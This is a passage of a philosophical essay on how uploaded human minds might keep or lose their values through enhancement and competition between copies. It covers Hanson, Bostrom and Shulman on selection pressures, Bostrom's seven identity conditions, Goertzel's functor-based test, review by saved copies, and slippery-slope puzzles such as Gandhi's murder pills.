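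Armstrong is probably right that people would protect the values they most feared losing, especially if they thought someone was trying to manipulate them. They are less likely to make all their values permanent. Armstrong himself would allow some slack and moral progress, but would stop his values from drifting too far from where they began.

### How protection could become value lock-in

Value lock-in means fixing values so that they can no longer change, even for good reasons. It is easier to enter than to leave, because an upload with open values can still lock them later. Once it does, it has no desire to change them and may have removed its ability to do so. If even a few people locked their values each year and nobody died, the number of locked minds would keep growing.

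An upload that locked its terminal values could still change some of its opinions by correcting factual mistakes. But a man whose hatred of foreigners was itself a terminal value would go on hating them whatever he learned. He might have good reason to regret this by a kinder person's standards, but the lock would stop him from becoming kinder.

Societies have often improved because their members changed their minds or died. Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94 percent in 2021. Some of that change came from persuasion and some from younger people replacing older ones. If the adults of 1958 had been uploads with locked values, most might still disapprove. Armstrong also worries that pernicious values could survive permanently and that humanity could split into factions that cannot agree.

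His idea of letting values change within limits is more attractive than locking them completely, and the rules proposed for slow enhancement have a similar aim. But someone has to set the limits. If the upload can move them whenever its current values recommend doing so, they offer little protection against a gradual slide. If it can never move them, any mistake in setting them becomes permanent.

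### Selection among copies

Even if every upload locked its values, the population's values could change. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 uploads are cautious about copying themselves and 10 are eager, and that the number of cautious uploads doubles every ten years while the number of eager ones doubles every year. After ten years there are 1,980 cautious uploads and 10,240 eager ones, so the eager make up 84 percent of the population. After twenty years they make up more than 99.9 percent.

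Suppose also that each cautious upload spends four evenings a week with friends, while the eager ones spend none. The average falls from almost four evenings to about 0.6 in the first ten years. No upload has changed, but a researcher who looked only at averages might conclude that uploading makes people lose interest in their friends. Faithful copying strengthens this effect, because every copy inherits the values that led to its creation.

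Sotala compares this kind of selection to an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman in 1967. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. Strands that copied faster took over. After 74 generations they had shrunk from 4,500 chemical units to 220, because they no longer needed most of the original sequence. Sotala fears that minds would similarly lose whatever did not help them multiply.

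The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, explains how this could happen through wages. In his example, an uploaded contract lawyer decides whether to allow a copy of herself. The copy would have to support itself, so she agrees if she expects its wages to be enough to make its life worth living. If wages are high, the copy could also repay the cost of its hardware. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes wages down. Copying continues until wages are near the lowest that any capable lawyer will accept. By then, a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of her.

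Hanson expects uploads that are too shy about copying themselves to lose out, along with those that copy wildly because they like having lots of copies. The winners would be those whose choices brought their copies the highest financial return over many generations. They would keep only the leisure that made them more productive. They would rarely have children, since a trained adult copy would be a better investment. A copy facing deletion after a failed project might think of it as being like forgetting a party after drinking too much.

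In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of running an upload by the time people have scanned 1,000 humans to compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful ways to adjust uploaded minds. Copies of the 1,000 most productive people would earn most wages and might work 12 hours a day. They need not feel hunger or pain, and Hanson thinks most would be glad to exist. Their approval is not very reassuring, though, because people who would have hated such a life would seldom have agreed to be copied into it.

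Changes in the values of individual uploads could speed up this selection. Hanson suggests that once the uploads most willing to work for low wages dominate, further change depends on how far their values can drift with age or adapt to hardship. Investors might choose people with unusually pliable values, and someone might try to change an upload's values with drug-like edits or even torture, restarting from the same saved mind after each attempt.

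In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes uploads that gradually outsource their abilities. They might first pay a specialised program to do their arithmetic, then use others to handle language and finally to make their personal decisions. An upload that preferred to do these things itself would lose business to more efficient competitors. Checking every copy for errors would not prevent this, because new motives can also arise through learning and enhancement, and a few people probably already have the motives that would spread.

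These predictions depend heavily on uploads having to earn a living. Hanson points out that an upload could resist copying and live indefinitely on investments, though its share of the population would shrink. Bostrom distinguishes this kind of decline from extinction. A tiny share would be a great loss to someone who wants to shape the whole future, but it might not matter to someone who only wants to go on loving their family.

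Hanson's forecast also assumes that uploads arrive while AI is still well short of human ability, so employers still need human minds. That now looks doubtful, because AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. If AI systems did nearly all paid work, copying uploads would be less profitable, but an upload without savings would have even more trouble paying for its hardware.

### Why competition would penalise slow enhancement

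An upload that pauses to examine each change gives its rivals time to get ahead. Suppose each enhancement raises productivity by 10 percent. A hasty upload takes one every year, while a careful one takes one every five years and spends the time between checking whether its values have changed. After ten years, the hasty upload produces about 2.6 times as much as before, and the careful one only 1.2 times as much. If competition has cut the price of their work by the same factor of 2.6, the careful upload earns about 47 percent of its original income. If its hardware took half its income at the start and still costs the same, the careful upload can no longer afford to run.

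In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competitive pressure could make risky enhancements widespread. Suppose a change makes most uploads more productive but gives some of them new values or drives them mad. An employer can replace the mad ones with copies of those that still work well. But an upload whose values have changed may also work well, so the employer has no reason to replace it and may never notice the change. Competition would therefore remove many failures that reduce output, but not value drift.

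Running faster would only partly help a careful upload. At 365 times human speed, it could fit a year's reflection into a day and fall very little behind its rivals. But according to Hanson, the cost of running an upload rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so a year's thinking would cost about the same whether it took a day or a year. The upload would need savings, or someone else willing to pay for thinking that earned no income.

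### Groups of copies that share their values

Shulman expects the most competitive uploads to form "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save one member's state when it was rested and alert, make a copy for each short task so that every worker started at its best, and delete the copy afterwards. Frequent deletion would also stop the copies' values from diverging, because no copy would live long enough to change much.

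Some people might accept deletion on these terms. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. People who don't think they would survive might still be willing to die for a cause, as some soldiers are.

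Restarting from a saved mind would prevent drift only while the group kept using the same one. Shulman also expects groups to test different training methods and alterations on thousands of copies, then base the next generation on whichever performed best. Each worker might be perfectly loyal to the mind it was copied from, even as the mind chosen for copying changed from one generation to the next. To preserve its original values, a group would have to test for them as carefully as it tested for productivity, and reject some of its most productive workers.

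In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that sharing values has drawbacks that Shulman underrates. Copies that learn different jobs become different, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. A group that keeps returning to one version would lose much of that learning. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights could provide most of the same benefits. For instance, a copy could agree before its creation to end its life when it could no longer pay for hardware. He accepts that copies trained for the same work would cooperate more easily, but sees no reason for groups to grow until one controls everything.

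His objection is convincing for an economy that needs many different skills, but less so for a police force or army, where a ruler may care more about loyalty than new ideas. Shulman warns that a government could watch everyone with copies of one trusted mind and replace each copy before it began to doubt its orders. The result could be a permanent dictatorship that imposes lock-in on people who never agreed to fix their values. The same methods could enforce a liberal constitution, or a treaty that lets uploads enhance themselves slowly without fear of falling behind.

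### Limits on copying

A government could ban copying, but Hanson would prefer to tax it and compensate the people whose wages fell. He expects a ban in one country to move the industry elsewhere or drive it underground. Bostrom similarly argues that a country that alone adopted policies favouring leisure and friendship over output would fall behind others. He thinks only a "singleton", a single authority able to settle questions for the whole world, could control this kind of evolution. It could be a democratic government or even a shared moral code with reliable enforcement. Sotala expects all such attempts to fail.

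In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley proposes that all copies of one person share a single vote and one set of rights. This would stop someone from winning elections by copying themselves a million times, but the copies could still compete for jobs. He would also ban some upgrades and allow others only on conditions such as a loss of mental privacy, and he doubts that anything less than a well-designed superintelligent AI could enforce the rules. One reader remarked that an authority could power down troublemakers or copy them less often. This would also be a form of selection, favouring obedient minds.

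An upload that wanted only to preserve its own values might not need to wait for a worldwide agreement. With enough savings, it could enhance itself as slowly as it liked and refuse to copy itself. But it would still depend on faster and more numerous uploads to respect its property, and Bostrom doubts they always would.

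## The conditions proposed for enhancement in stages

Even a slow enhancement can have a result the person never wanted. Writers who think someone could become posthuman and remain the same person have therefore proposed conditions beyond slowness, and one of these writers has tried to define "still the same mind" mathematically.

### Bostrom's seven conditions

Bostrom describes a change that would probably go too far, in which an ordinary man named Joe Bloggs gradually turns into the composer Joseph Haydn and loses all his own memories, goals and skills. Haydn may have had the better life, but it is doubtful that Bloggs would still exist to enjoy it. Becoming posthuman could be different, because a person could gain abilities and keep most of what they already had. Bostrom thinks identity could obviously be preserved, at least in the short run, if the only change were a much longer life.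 He is less sure about radical gains in intelligence or emotional capacity, and says the case for preserved identity is strongest if seven conditions hold. He lists them without much explanation, but it is fairly clear what each would protect.

1. The changes add new abilities or improve old ones, and the person gives up no ability they already had. This protects the parts of their present life that depend on those abilities.
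2. The changes come gradually, over a long period. Each stage then resembles the one before, and there is time to notice a mistake.
3. The person freely and competently chooses each step. This protects them from an employer who wants a more productive worker, and from changes they do not understand.
4. The new abilities do not stop the person from using the old ones from time to time. Without this, someone might keep an ability in theory and never exercise it again.
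5. The person keeps their old memories and many of their basic desires and dispositions. These are most of the links that Parfit counts as psychological connectedness.
6. The person keeps many of their relationships and social ties. This protects their friends and family too, and keeps the upload among people who knew it before.
7. The transformation fits the person's life story and their idea of who they are. They can then explain how they came to be as they are.

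Only the condition about memories and desires protects values directly, and it is loose because it only requires that "many" of them be kept. A person with a hundred basic desires could keep ninety-nine, and so meet the condition, but lose their love for their children. They would do better to name, before the first step, the few desires they would refuse to lose.

It is also hard to add abilities without losing any. Bostrom notes that even growing up makes people lose the ability to learn a new language without an accent. An addition can also have unwelcome effects on the rest of a person's character. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, gives the example of a drug that makes individuals more cooperative but can also strengthen their preference for their own group, which can lead to conflict between groups. Someone who took it might treat strangers worse, even though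 they had lost no disposition.

Two of the conditions, gradual change and lasting relationships, can conflict. If a woman of forty spreads her enhancement over sixty years, most of the friends she started with will be dead before she finishes, unless they have uploaded too. A faster schedule would let her keep them for more of the process but give everyone less time to adjust. The enhanced person in Bostrom's story, who drops the old friends from the pub, might still satisfy the second condition, since Bostrom asks only that many relationships last.

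The condition that changes fit into a life story is probably the weakest, because people can fit almost any change into one. The woman who raised her mood step by step until she stopped worrying about her son could say that she had finally learned to relax. A change would be hard to fit only if it had no connection to the person's earlier life, such as one caused by a technician's error.

Bostrom does not think all seven conditions have to hold, and growing up breaks at least three of them. A baby does not competently choose to become an adult, and the adult remembers nothing of being a baby and has lost the ability to pick up accents. Either the conditions are stricter than they need to be, or growing up is acceptable for some reason they don't cover. The second seems more likely, since a baby has even fewer commitments to lose than the six-year-old with his toy train. If so, the fact that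 children grow up without meeting some of the conditions is not enough to justify an upload in skipping them.

Applying all seven conditions strictly would restrict how much an upload could change. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) argues that the obvious replies to worries about identity either fail or make the transhumanist project much less radical and less appealing. An upload that insisted on keeping every ability and most of its desires and friends might never get far beyond the human range. Someone who mainly wants to preserve their values could accept this limit, but it would disappoint anyone who wanted to find out what posthuman life is like.

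### Gradual change and a species that matures overnight

Gradual change is the condition people most often propose on its own. Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, uses it to answer a puzzle from Aristotle. Someone who wishes for a friend to become a god seems to be wishing for the friend to stop existing and a god to take their place. Walker applies the puzzle to the right to enhance oneself, which covers only the person who holds it. If people could not survive becoming posthuman, anyone who tried would end their own life and create someone else, who had never consented to the experiment.

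Walker suspects that Aristotle's conclusion is persuasive partly because people picture the friend turning into a god in an instant. If the friend grew imperceptibly wiser each day for decades, people might be less inclined to say that the friend no longer existed. He uses "gradualism" for the view that a person may survive even a radical change if it happens gradually.

His example is grafting fetal neurons into the brain. Surgeons had already done this in seven patients with Huntington's disease, and when one died of other causes 18 months later, an autopsy showed that the new tissue had become part of the brain. Surgeons might try the same operation to make a healthy volunteer more intelligent. If gradualism is true, adding too many neurons at once could end the volunteer's existence, while adding them a few at a time would not. People could then claim a right to become posthuman through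 a long series of small operations, but not overnight.

Walker then questions gradualism with an invented species, *Homo lamarkian*, from a South Pacific island. Its newborns look just like human babies, but when they are two days old they turn overnight into adults who have mastered their language and know their culture, because both are somehow encoded in their DNA. The islanders consider the baby and the adult one individual, and Walker asks whether they would be wrong, given that caterpillars turn into butterflies. He thinks people may favour gradual change because it is the only kind they are used to seeing in one another.

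One could object that the islanders' change is natural and enhancement is not. Walker replies that it is already natural for humans to choose what kind of person to become, for instance through education and friendships. He does not develop the argument further, and he describes his questions about the species as rhetorical and in need of more work.

The example is fairly good evidence that a sudden change need not destroy someone. It is much weaker evidence about values, because a two-day-old has hardly any. A closer comparison would be an islander who had been married for twenty years and then went through a second transformation overnight, where the main question would be whether she still loved her husband.

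Bostrom gives the example of a man on death row with one day to live who is pardoned and can expect another forty years. His remaining life instantly becomes 14,610 times as long, and he may be stunned, but nobody thinks he has ceased to exist. The pardon changes his prospects without rearranging his mind. So the danger in a sudden enhancement probably comes from how much it alters at once, and from the lack of any point at which the person could stop. But if the change were too slow for anyone to notice, as Walker imagines, nobody would think of stopping it.

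Gradualism also needs a way to measure time, which is harder for uploads than for people. Technicians could spread a hundred small changes over ten years and keep the upload switched off in between. The process would be gradual by the calendar, but the upload would wake up with all hundred changes at once.

### The links between one stage and the next

*Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, compares someone who carefully plans and works to become a better person with someone who takes a pill and immediately becomes exactly as good. It argues that the slow route is better in itself, even though both people end up the same, because more intentions, deliberations and desires connect the earlier person with the later one. This reason does not depend on how much time the change takes. Nor does it depend on effort, since if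 effort were the reason, anyone could make an achievement more valuable by making it pointlessly difficult.

The argument assumes that the value of a moment can depend on what came before it. For example, 365 people who each live for one day do not seem to have the same total value as one person who lives for 365 days. A racist who comes to care about everyone through years of reflection and experience passes through many stages, each closely tied to the next, whereas a drug with the same effect might leave only a few. The post concludes that a nearly instant enhancement is closer to death than a gradual one, and that this counts against it even if the result is excellent.

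The post extends the argument to brain emulations that rapidly improve themselves. For them, the important factor is how many stages of life the person goes through between one improvement and the next. If an upload lived for a year before its first upgrade, and each later upgrade came after half as long as the one before, only about 17 hours would separate the ninth upgrade from the tenth. But if every upgrade also doubled the upload's speed, it could still fit a year's worth of thinking into those 17 hours. Fast improvement by the clock therefore need not mean fewer stages, although outsiders would have little time to interact with the upload between upgrades.

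The comparison between the plan and the pill is a little unfair, because the post imagines someone who just happens to take the pill. Someone else might think about taking it for a year, discuss it with friends and remember every argument afterwards. Taking the pill would then fulfil a long-standing intention, much as the plan did.

A person can also have many links to their earlier self and still lose their values. A man who joins a cult may deliberate every day for five years about how to become a better member, with each day's intentions connecting him to the next, and end up cutting off his family. The reformed racist is a more reassuring case mainly because he had reasons for changing and could have rejected them. This suggests that slowness is valuable because it gives a person time to consider reasons, and that it does little good if they don't use the time that way.

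### Goertzel's definition

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more formal test in "When Should Two Minds Be Considered Versions of One Another?" (*International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, 2012). He wanted to know when an imperfect upload still counts as a continuation of the original person, and when a mind that grows quickly after uploading stops being a continuation of its earlier self. He had sketched the central idea in a 2011 blog post, *Mind World Correspondence Principle*.

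Goertzel represents a mind as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a state the mind can be in, such as being worried, and each arrow is a change from one state to another. Following several arrows in order gives a path. If a path P ends where another path Q begins, they join to make a longer path, "P then Q".

Comparing two minds requires a mapping, F, that matches each path in one mind with a path in the other. Ideally, it should make no difference whether one joins two paths and then finds the match for the whole, or finds a match for each part and then joins the matches:

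F(P then Q) = F(P) then F(Q)

Mathematicians call a mapping with this property a functor. No two real minds would match exactly, so Goertzel requires only an approximate functor, for which the two sides of the equation are approximately equal. Because the match can be better or worse, he distinguishes close instances of a mind from distant ones.

An example with very few states shows how this works. An uploaded woman sometimes worries about her brother, calls him and feels relieved:

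worried → calling → relieved

Let P be the step from worried to calling, and Q the step from calling to relieved. She then has an enhancement that makes her better at reasoning, which adds a fourth state:

worried → reasoning → calling → relieved

F matches P with the path from worried through reasoning to calling, and Q with the step from calling to relieved. Joining these gives the whole four-state path. If the enhanced woman goes through all four states whenever her earlier self would have gone from worry to relief, the equation holds exactly, and her new mind contains the old pattern even though she thinks more than she used to.

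Now imagine that when she worries, she usually works out that her brother is probably fine and feels relieved without calling. The match for the whole of "P then Q" becomes:

worried → reasoning → relieved

The matches for the separate parts still include the call, because on the rare occasions when she calls him, reasoning leads her to do so and she feels relieved afterwards. The two sides of the equation now differ by one state. If the distance between two paths is the number of states that must be added or removed to make them the same, the error is 1. She is a close instance of her earlier self only if one accepts an error of that size, and the mathematics does not determine how much error is acceptable.

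Goertzel also requires that a mind that keeps growing be able to predict roughly what it will become before it changes, and to recognise the change afterwards as one it went through. He argues that if growth is smooth enough, the mind will have a continuous self and a rough understanding of its own development as it happens. The requirement would rule out a leap into a life nobody can imagine beforehand, like that of L. A. Paul's vampire, but it would still allow a change the person dreads. For example, the woman who edited her mood could correctly predict at every step that she would worry a little less, and recognise afterwards that she did.

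In the blog post, Goertzel also considers the case where the original person is still alive after uploading. Both minds would then change. He suggests that the upload would remain a good one as long as the mappings between the two changed in an orderly way, which he describes using the idea of a "natural transformation" from category theory. He adds that the upload might not want to stay aligned with the original.

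### A blank mind that passes the test

Preserving joined paths is not enough to make one mind a version of another. For example, a mind might have only one state, a permanent blank. F can then match every path in the woman's mind, including P, Q and "P then Q", with staying blank. Joining the matches for P and Q also gives staying blank, so the error is 0. By this measure, the blank mind is a perfect version of the woman, and a better one than her enhanced self who skips the call.

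Goertzel's blog post uses a mapping weighted by goals, but this doesn't exclude the blank mind. The natural way to apply such weights is to count an error more heavily when it affects something the mind is trying to achieve. If sequences involving her brother matter ten times as much to the woman as others do, skipping the call produces an error of 10 instead of 1. This is an improvement, because missing calls to her brother should count for more than missing a television programme. But the blank mind's error is still 0, because any weight multiplied by 0 is 0, so in this case the weights widen the gap in its favour.

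Goertzel's principle concerns reasonably intelligent minds, and requiring both minds to be intelligent would exclude a blank mind. But the same method would work with any mind that could stay in one state. The mapping F could match the woman's whole life with one moment of a brilliant stranger's life. The restriction therefore has to apply to F itself.

One possible condition is that the mapping must not merge states that matter. *Action is the primary key* (2024), which uses functors to model memory and reasoning, requires a mapping between two structures to keep the first structure's objects distinct if all of them are essential. Under this condition, the woman's worry and relief could not both become blankness. Somebody would have to decide which of her states were essential, since she could presumably stop distinguishing two brands of tea and still be herself.

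Another possibility is to require matching states to have similar value for the two minds. Researchers already do something like this with Markov decision processes, mathematical models of an agent that moves between states by acting and receives a reward for each action. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the standard rule for mapping one such process onto a simpler one. Both the rewards and the transitions must match, and the mapping must reach every state of the simpler process. In an example from *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), four states that lead only to one another can all merge into one if they give the same reward, but if one of them gives a larger reward, it has to stay separate.

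The same rule works on the woman's three states. Say she rates being worried at −1, calling at 0 and being relieved at 2. A blank state can have only one rating, and the best compromise is 0.5, which is wrong by 1.5 for both worry and relief. Any tolerance below 1.5 therefore excludes the blank mind. Some tolerance is necessary, because requiring an exact match would reject nearly everyone. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) describes a common solution, which measures the distance between two states by combining the difference in their rewards with the difference in what is likely to happen next.

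Comparing ratings would also detect the slide into permanent bliss. If the woman had adjusted her mood until she rated all three states at 10, the ratings would be wrong by 11, 10 and 8. The comparison works only if her baseline self, the person she was before the first enhancement, recorded her ratings and set the weights. Otherwise an enhanced woman who no longer cared about her brother could give the calls a weight of zero, and dropping them would not affect the result.

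Even with these repairs, the definition would accept some minds that it should reject. An upload might worry about its shares, call its broker and feel relieved, with the ratings −1, 0 and 2. All its states would be distinct and its values would match the woman's, but it would care about its shares instead of her brother. Goertzel's principle also relates a mind's states to events in the world, which suggests requiring the same event to produce matching states in both minds. The upload would fail this requirement, because if her brother went a fortnight without calling, the woman would worry and the upload would not.

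Another problem is that a large enough posthuman mind might keep a complete working model of its former self but never act on it. The original woman's mind would still match that model perfectly. The mapping could instead run from the whole of the enhanced mind to the original, so that everything the posthuman thinks and does has to correspond to something in the woman. The blog post leaves unclear which direction is correct, because Goertzel first describes Y as the original mind and X as its upload, then swaps them in the next sentence.

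Enhancement becomes harder if the mapping runs the other way, from posthuman emotions to human ones. An emotion that no human has ever felt would then have to match some human emotion, and if none was close enough, the posthuman would fail the test just for feeling it. There may be no mapping that lets a mind grow freely and also guarantees that its old self is still in charge.

Another limitation of the repaired definition is that it can show how much the woman's values have changed but not why, and better mathematics would not fix this. Her rating for her brother's silence might rise from −1 to 1 because she has learned that he goes quiet when he is busy and happy, or because a technician has dulled her affection. Someone still has to find out the reason before approving the next step.

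### Doubling working memory

People use working memory to keep a phone number in mind while looking for a pen. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that most adults can hold about four items at once. The uploaded woman decides to increase her capacity from four items to eight, adding one at a time and living for a year at each level before the next step.

Even if the uploaded person's working memory grows by only one item at a time, the effect on her thinking may grow faster than the number of items. Four items can form 6 pairs, and eight can form 28. If she thinks partly by comparing things in pairs, going from four items to five gives her 4 new comparisons, and going from seven to eight gives her 7. She would therefore have a reason to wait longer before the later steps.

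She seems to give up no abilities, but she might no longer be able to lose herself in a detective novel, because she keeps all the clues in mind and guesses the murderer by the third chapter. An upload can meet the condition about using old abilities unusually easily, since she can set her memory back to four items for an evening and enjoy the book. She may do this less often over time, because someone used to eight items will probably find four frustrating.

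Her first choice can be reasonably competent. She knows how much more she can keep in mind when she is rested than when she is tired, and holding a fifth item in mind may feel like being especially well rested. The eighth is further from anything she has experienced, but she will have lived with seven for a year by the time she decides on it. That choice would be less free if her employer had started hiring only people who can hold eight.

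The enhancement does not alter her memories. It is not meant to alter her desires either, but it could, because she now notices when her brother's story contradicts what he said ten minutes earlier. If she learns this way that he has been lying to her about money, she will trust him less, and most people would think that reasonable. But her affection may also fade merely because she gets tired of waiting for him to finish his sentences, even though she has learned nothing about him.

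A year between steps also gives her time to make plans and carry them out, so many intentions link each stage to the next. To meet Goertzel's requirement, she writes down a prediction before she starts. She expects to be quicker at work and a little impatient, and to keep calling her brother every Sunday.

Four years later, her predictions about work and impatience have proved right, but she calls her brother only every other Sunday. She remembers their conversations so well that she can usually tell he is fine without asking. Her memories and most of her relationships are intact, she chose every step, and she can easily explain her life as that of someone who always liked to think things through. Her enhancement would probably meet Bostrom's conditions. A comparison with the weights she chose at the start would show that something important to her had halved. If she used to call only to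 make sure her brother was all right, she has kept her values and changed only how she acts on them. If she also called because she liked talking to him, she may have lost something that her new abilities can't replace.

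## Reflection between stages, and how approved steps add up

A pause for reflection could be much more useful if people could consult a saved copy of themselves instead of thinking alone. If the woman who doubled her working memory had saved a copy beforehand, she could wake it and ask whether it calls her brother to check on him or because it enjoys talking to him. But she would have to decide whose opinion counts when she and the copy disagree.

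### What a pause could consist of

A careful pause would begin before the enhancement. The woman saves a complete copy of her mind, leaves it switched off, and writes down what she expects the change to do to her. She makes only one change, because with two she could not tell which had cooled her feelings. She lives with it long enough to notice slow effects, perhaps for a year. Finally, she compares her prediction with what happened and either keeps the change or undoes it.

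The copy would be a better record than her memory, which the enhancement might have altered. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could keep stored values intact for millions of years, and that copies in many places would survive any local accident. Someone could still destroy all the copies deliberately, so she would want several people she trusts to keep one each.

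Her values might have changed during the year even without the enhancement, perhaps because of a new job or a quarrel. Unlike a biological human, an upload could test this by waking a second copy at the start of the year and leaving it unenhanced. Suppose that by the end of the year the enhanced woman calls her brother half as often as before, and the unenhanced one calls a third less often. Most of the decline then probably has nothing to do with her memory. But two copies would also differ by chance, and her brother might behave differently if two copies of his sister were calling him. Running twenty copies of each kind would average out the chance differences, but it would create forty people to answer one question, and somebody would have to decide what happened to them afterwards.

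She could undo the change by restoring the saved copy, which would bring back the woman of a year ago with no memory of anything since. Or she could set her working memory back to its old size, which would keep the woman who had lived through the year, with her memories and new friends, but might not bring back her old values. For example, if she had lost patience with her brother because she noticed how often he contradicted himself, she would still know that he does.

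### Who should judge the change

The enhanced woman knows the most about the change, because she alone knows what it is like to hold eight items in mind and she remembers her reasons for what she did during the year. But she judges the year by the standards she has at the end of it, so her approval proves little. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) points out in *On the limits of idealized values* that someone able to brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make that person regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

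She also has a strong motive to hide what has changed if a bad review means that last year's copy will replace her. For example, she might call her brother every Sunday until the review is over. Reviewers would therefore need to examine her behaviour from before she knew they were looking, or inspect the program itself.

The saved copy still has the old standards, so it would notice losses that no longer bother her. But it may also reject things merely because it does not understand them. Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny flowing machines, and tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It can explain the appeal only by a vague comparison with abstract jazz, and Carlsmith cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or lost its way.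 A copy from one step back would be much better placed to judge the change, since it would only have to imagine remembering one more item, but a copy from fifty steps back might be as baffled as Carlsmith.

However, the copy's own interests give it a reason to reject the change, since it may get to live if it rejects the change but goes back to being a file if it approves. She could remove this incentive by promising it the same future whatever it decided.

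A copy is also easy to manipulate, because it forgets each conversation when someone restores it. The enhanced woman could try a hundred ways of describing her year and report only the one that won approval, so an independent reviewer should present the case. Even then, the copy may have no settled opinion to give. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing a life-changing decision have any preferences on which to base it. If the copy forms its opinion only when asked, its answer might depend on whether it hears first about her success at work or about the missed calls. The reviewer could test this by waking several copies and varying the order.

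The enhancement has not altered other people's memories of her. Her brother remembers that she never used to interrupt him. But he cannot tell whether she calls less because she is bored or because she already knows he is fine. He may also want her to stay the same for his own sake, just as her employer may want her to keep getting faster. After enough enhancement, she could probably persuade either of them to agree with her. And if everyone she knows is enhancing at the same rate, their values may all drift together without anyone noticing.

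She could require all three judges to approve before keeping a change. Suppose each judge would miss a bad change 30 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three would then miss it 2.7 percent of the time. But if each also wrongly rejects 20 percent of good changes, the rule would block almost half of them. Someone who mainly fears losing their values might accept that. However, the judges' mistakes would not be independent if they all relied on the same account of the year.

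### When undoing a change ends someone

In "Growing Up Is Hard", Yudkowsky wrote that someone who changed themselves the wrong way might be "murdered or suspended to disk" and replaced by an earlier backup. A reader objected that restoring a backup soon after a mistake would be more like wasting a day and then forgetting it than like murder.

The reader seems right about a day. People sometimes forget an evening after drinking or taking a sedative, and nobody thinks that someone has died. But an upload that had lived with a change for ten years might have friends who never knew the earlier version, and perhaps a child. If it wanted to continue, restoring the old copy would end a life it valued and take it away from those people. A one-year trial falls in between. Undoing a change is easier to justify after a shorter trial, but shorter trials miss slow changes, which are the ones a person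 is least likely to notice unaided.

The woman could agree in advance that a bad review would lead to restoration. Her enhanced self would remember the agreement but might no longer accept it. Patients can normally withdraw consent until an operation begins, and it would be strange to give her less protection against a procedure that would end her. Copies ready to sacrifice themselves for a group, like those Shulman describes, might keep the agreement willingly. Most people are not like that, and an upload that had come to love its new life would have more reason than most to refuse.

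Another option is to restart the saved copy and let the enhanced woman live on elsewhere. Nobody dies, but both women want the same house, savings and relationship with their brother. Restarting the copy would ensure that someone with the old values still existed, but the enhanced woman could keep enhancing herself and drift further. This may satisfy a person who wants her values to survive somewhere, but it would not reassure someone who fears what her successor might do.

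Refusing the next enhancement is much easier to justify than undoing the last one, because a refusal leaves the enhanced woman as she is and only denies her an ability she has never had. A good procedure would therefore be designed to stop early enough that enhancements seldom had to be undone.

### Gandhi and the murder pills

Even with honest judges and a harmless way to undo mistakes, a series of approved steps could lead to a mind that the baseline self would have rejected outright. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, illustrates this by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die. But taking a million dollars for a pill that makes him only 1 percent less reluctant to kill seems harmless, and he could give the money to charity.

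After careful thought, Gandhi might decide to take five of these pills and stop at 95 percent of his original pacifism. But the 95-percent Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares slightly less about pacifism and thinks 90 percent would be fine. If each Gandhi accepts a successor 5 percent more murderous than himself, he eventually becomes someone who kills everyone he sees.

This can happen even if each Gandhi is careful and nobody deceives him. Pausing before each pill would not prevent it if the current Gandhi were the judge. Asking a copy saved just before the latest pill would not help either, because that copy would also tolerate a 1 percent change. The original Gandhi would object to the sixth pill, but neither method consults him at that point.

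Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary limit that a person commits to defending. The original Gandhi could vow to take only five pills. If he did not trust himself, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. The 95-percent Gandhi would want to move the fence to 90 percent, so the friend would have to ignore him. The threat would also fail if the pills made Gandhi indifferent to his possessions, so it must involve something they will not stop him from valuing.

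A limit is easier to keep if it stands out from the points around it. Alexander describes planning to stop a computer game at midnight, then finding that ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep. The same reasoning applies at 12:10, and every ten minutes after that until sunrise. Midnight is a better limit than 12:10 because it is a round number, and once he passes it there is no equally obvious place to stop. An upload might similarly set its limit at the greatest ability any human has had, rather than slightly above it.

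### The man who never changes his mind

Freezing Gandhi's values would solve his problem, because the pills work by changing what he wants. But people whose values are stable can make a similar mistake. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man wearing a medical device that sends electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he can stay at his current setting or receive $10,000 to go up by one, but he can never go down. After 1,000 increases, he has $10 million but is in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

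At the start of each week, the man can try different settings before the dial returns to its previous position. He can learn how much pain he has accepted by comparing 300 with 0, but not by comparing it with 301. An upload that compared each enhancement only with the previous stage would always be making the second, uninformative kind of comparison.

The man can know how much pain he is in and still not know when to stop. At 300, moving up one more setting would earn him another $10,000, and he would feel no difference. If he faced only the choice between 300 and 301, with none to follow, taking the money would be reasonable. Quinn argues that he should make a sensible plan at the start and stick to it, provided that he foresaw the facts correctly.

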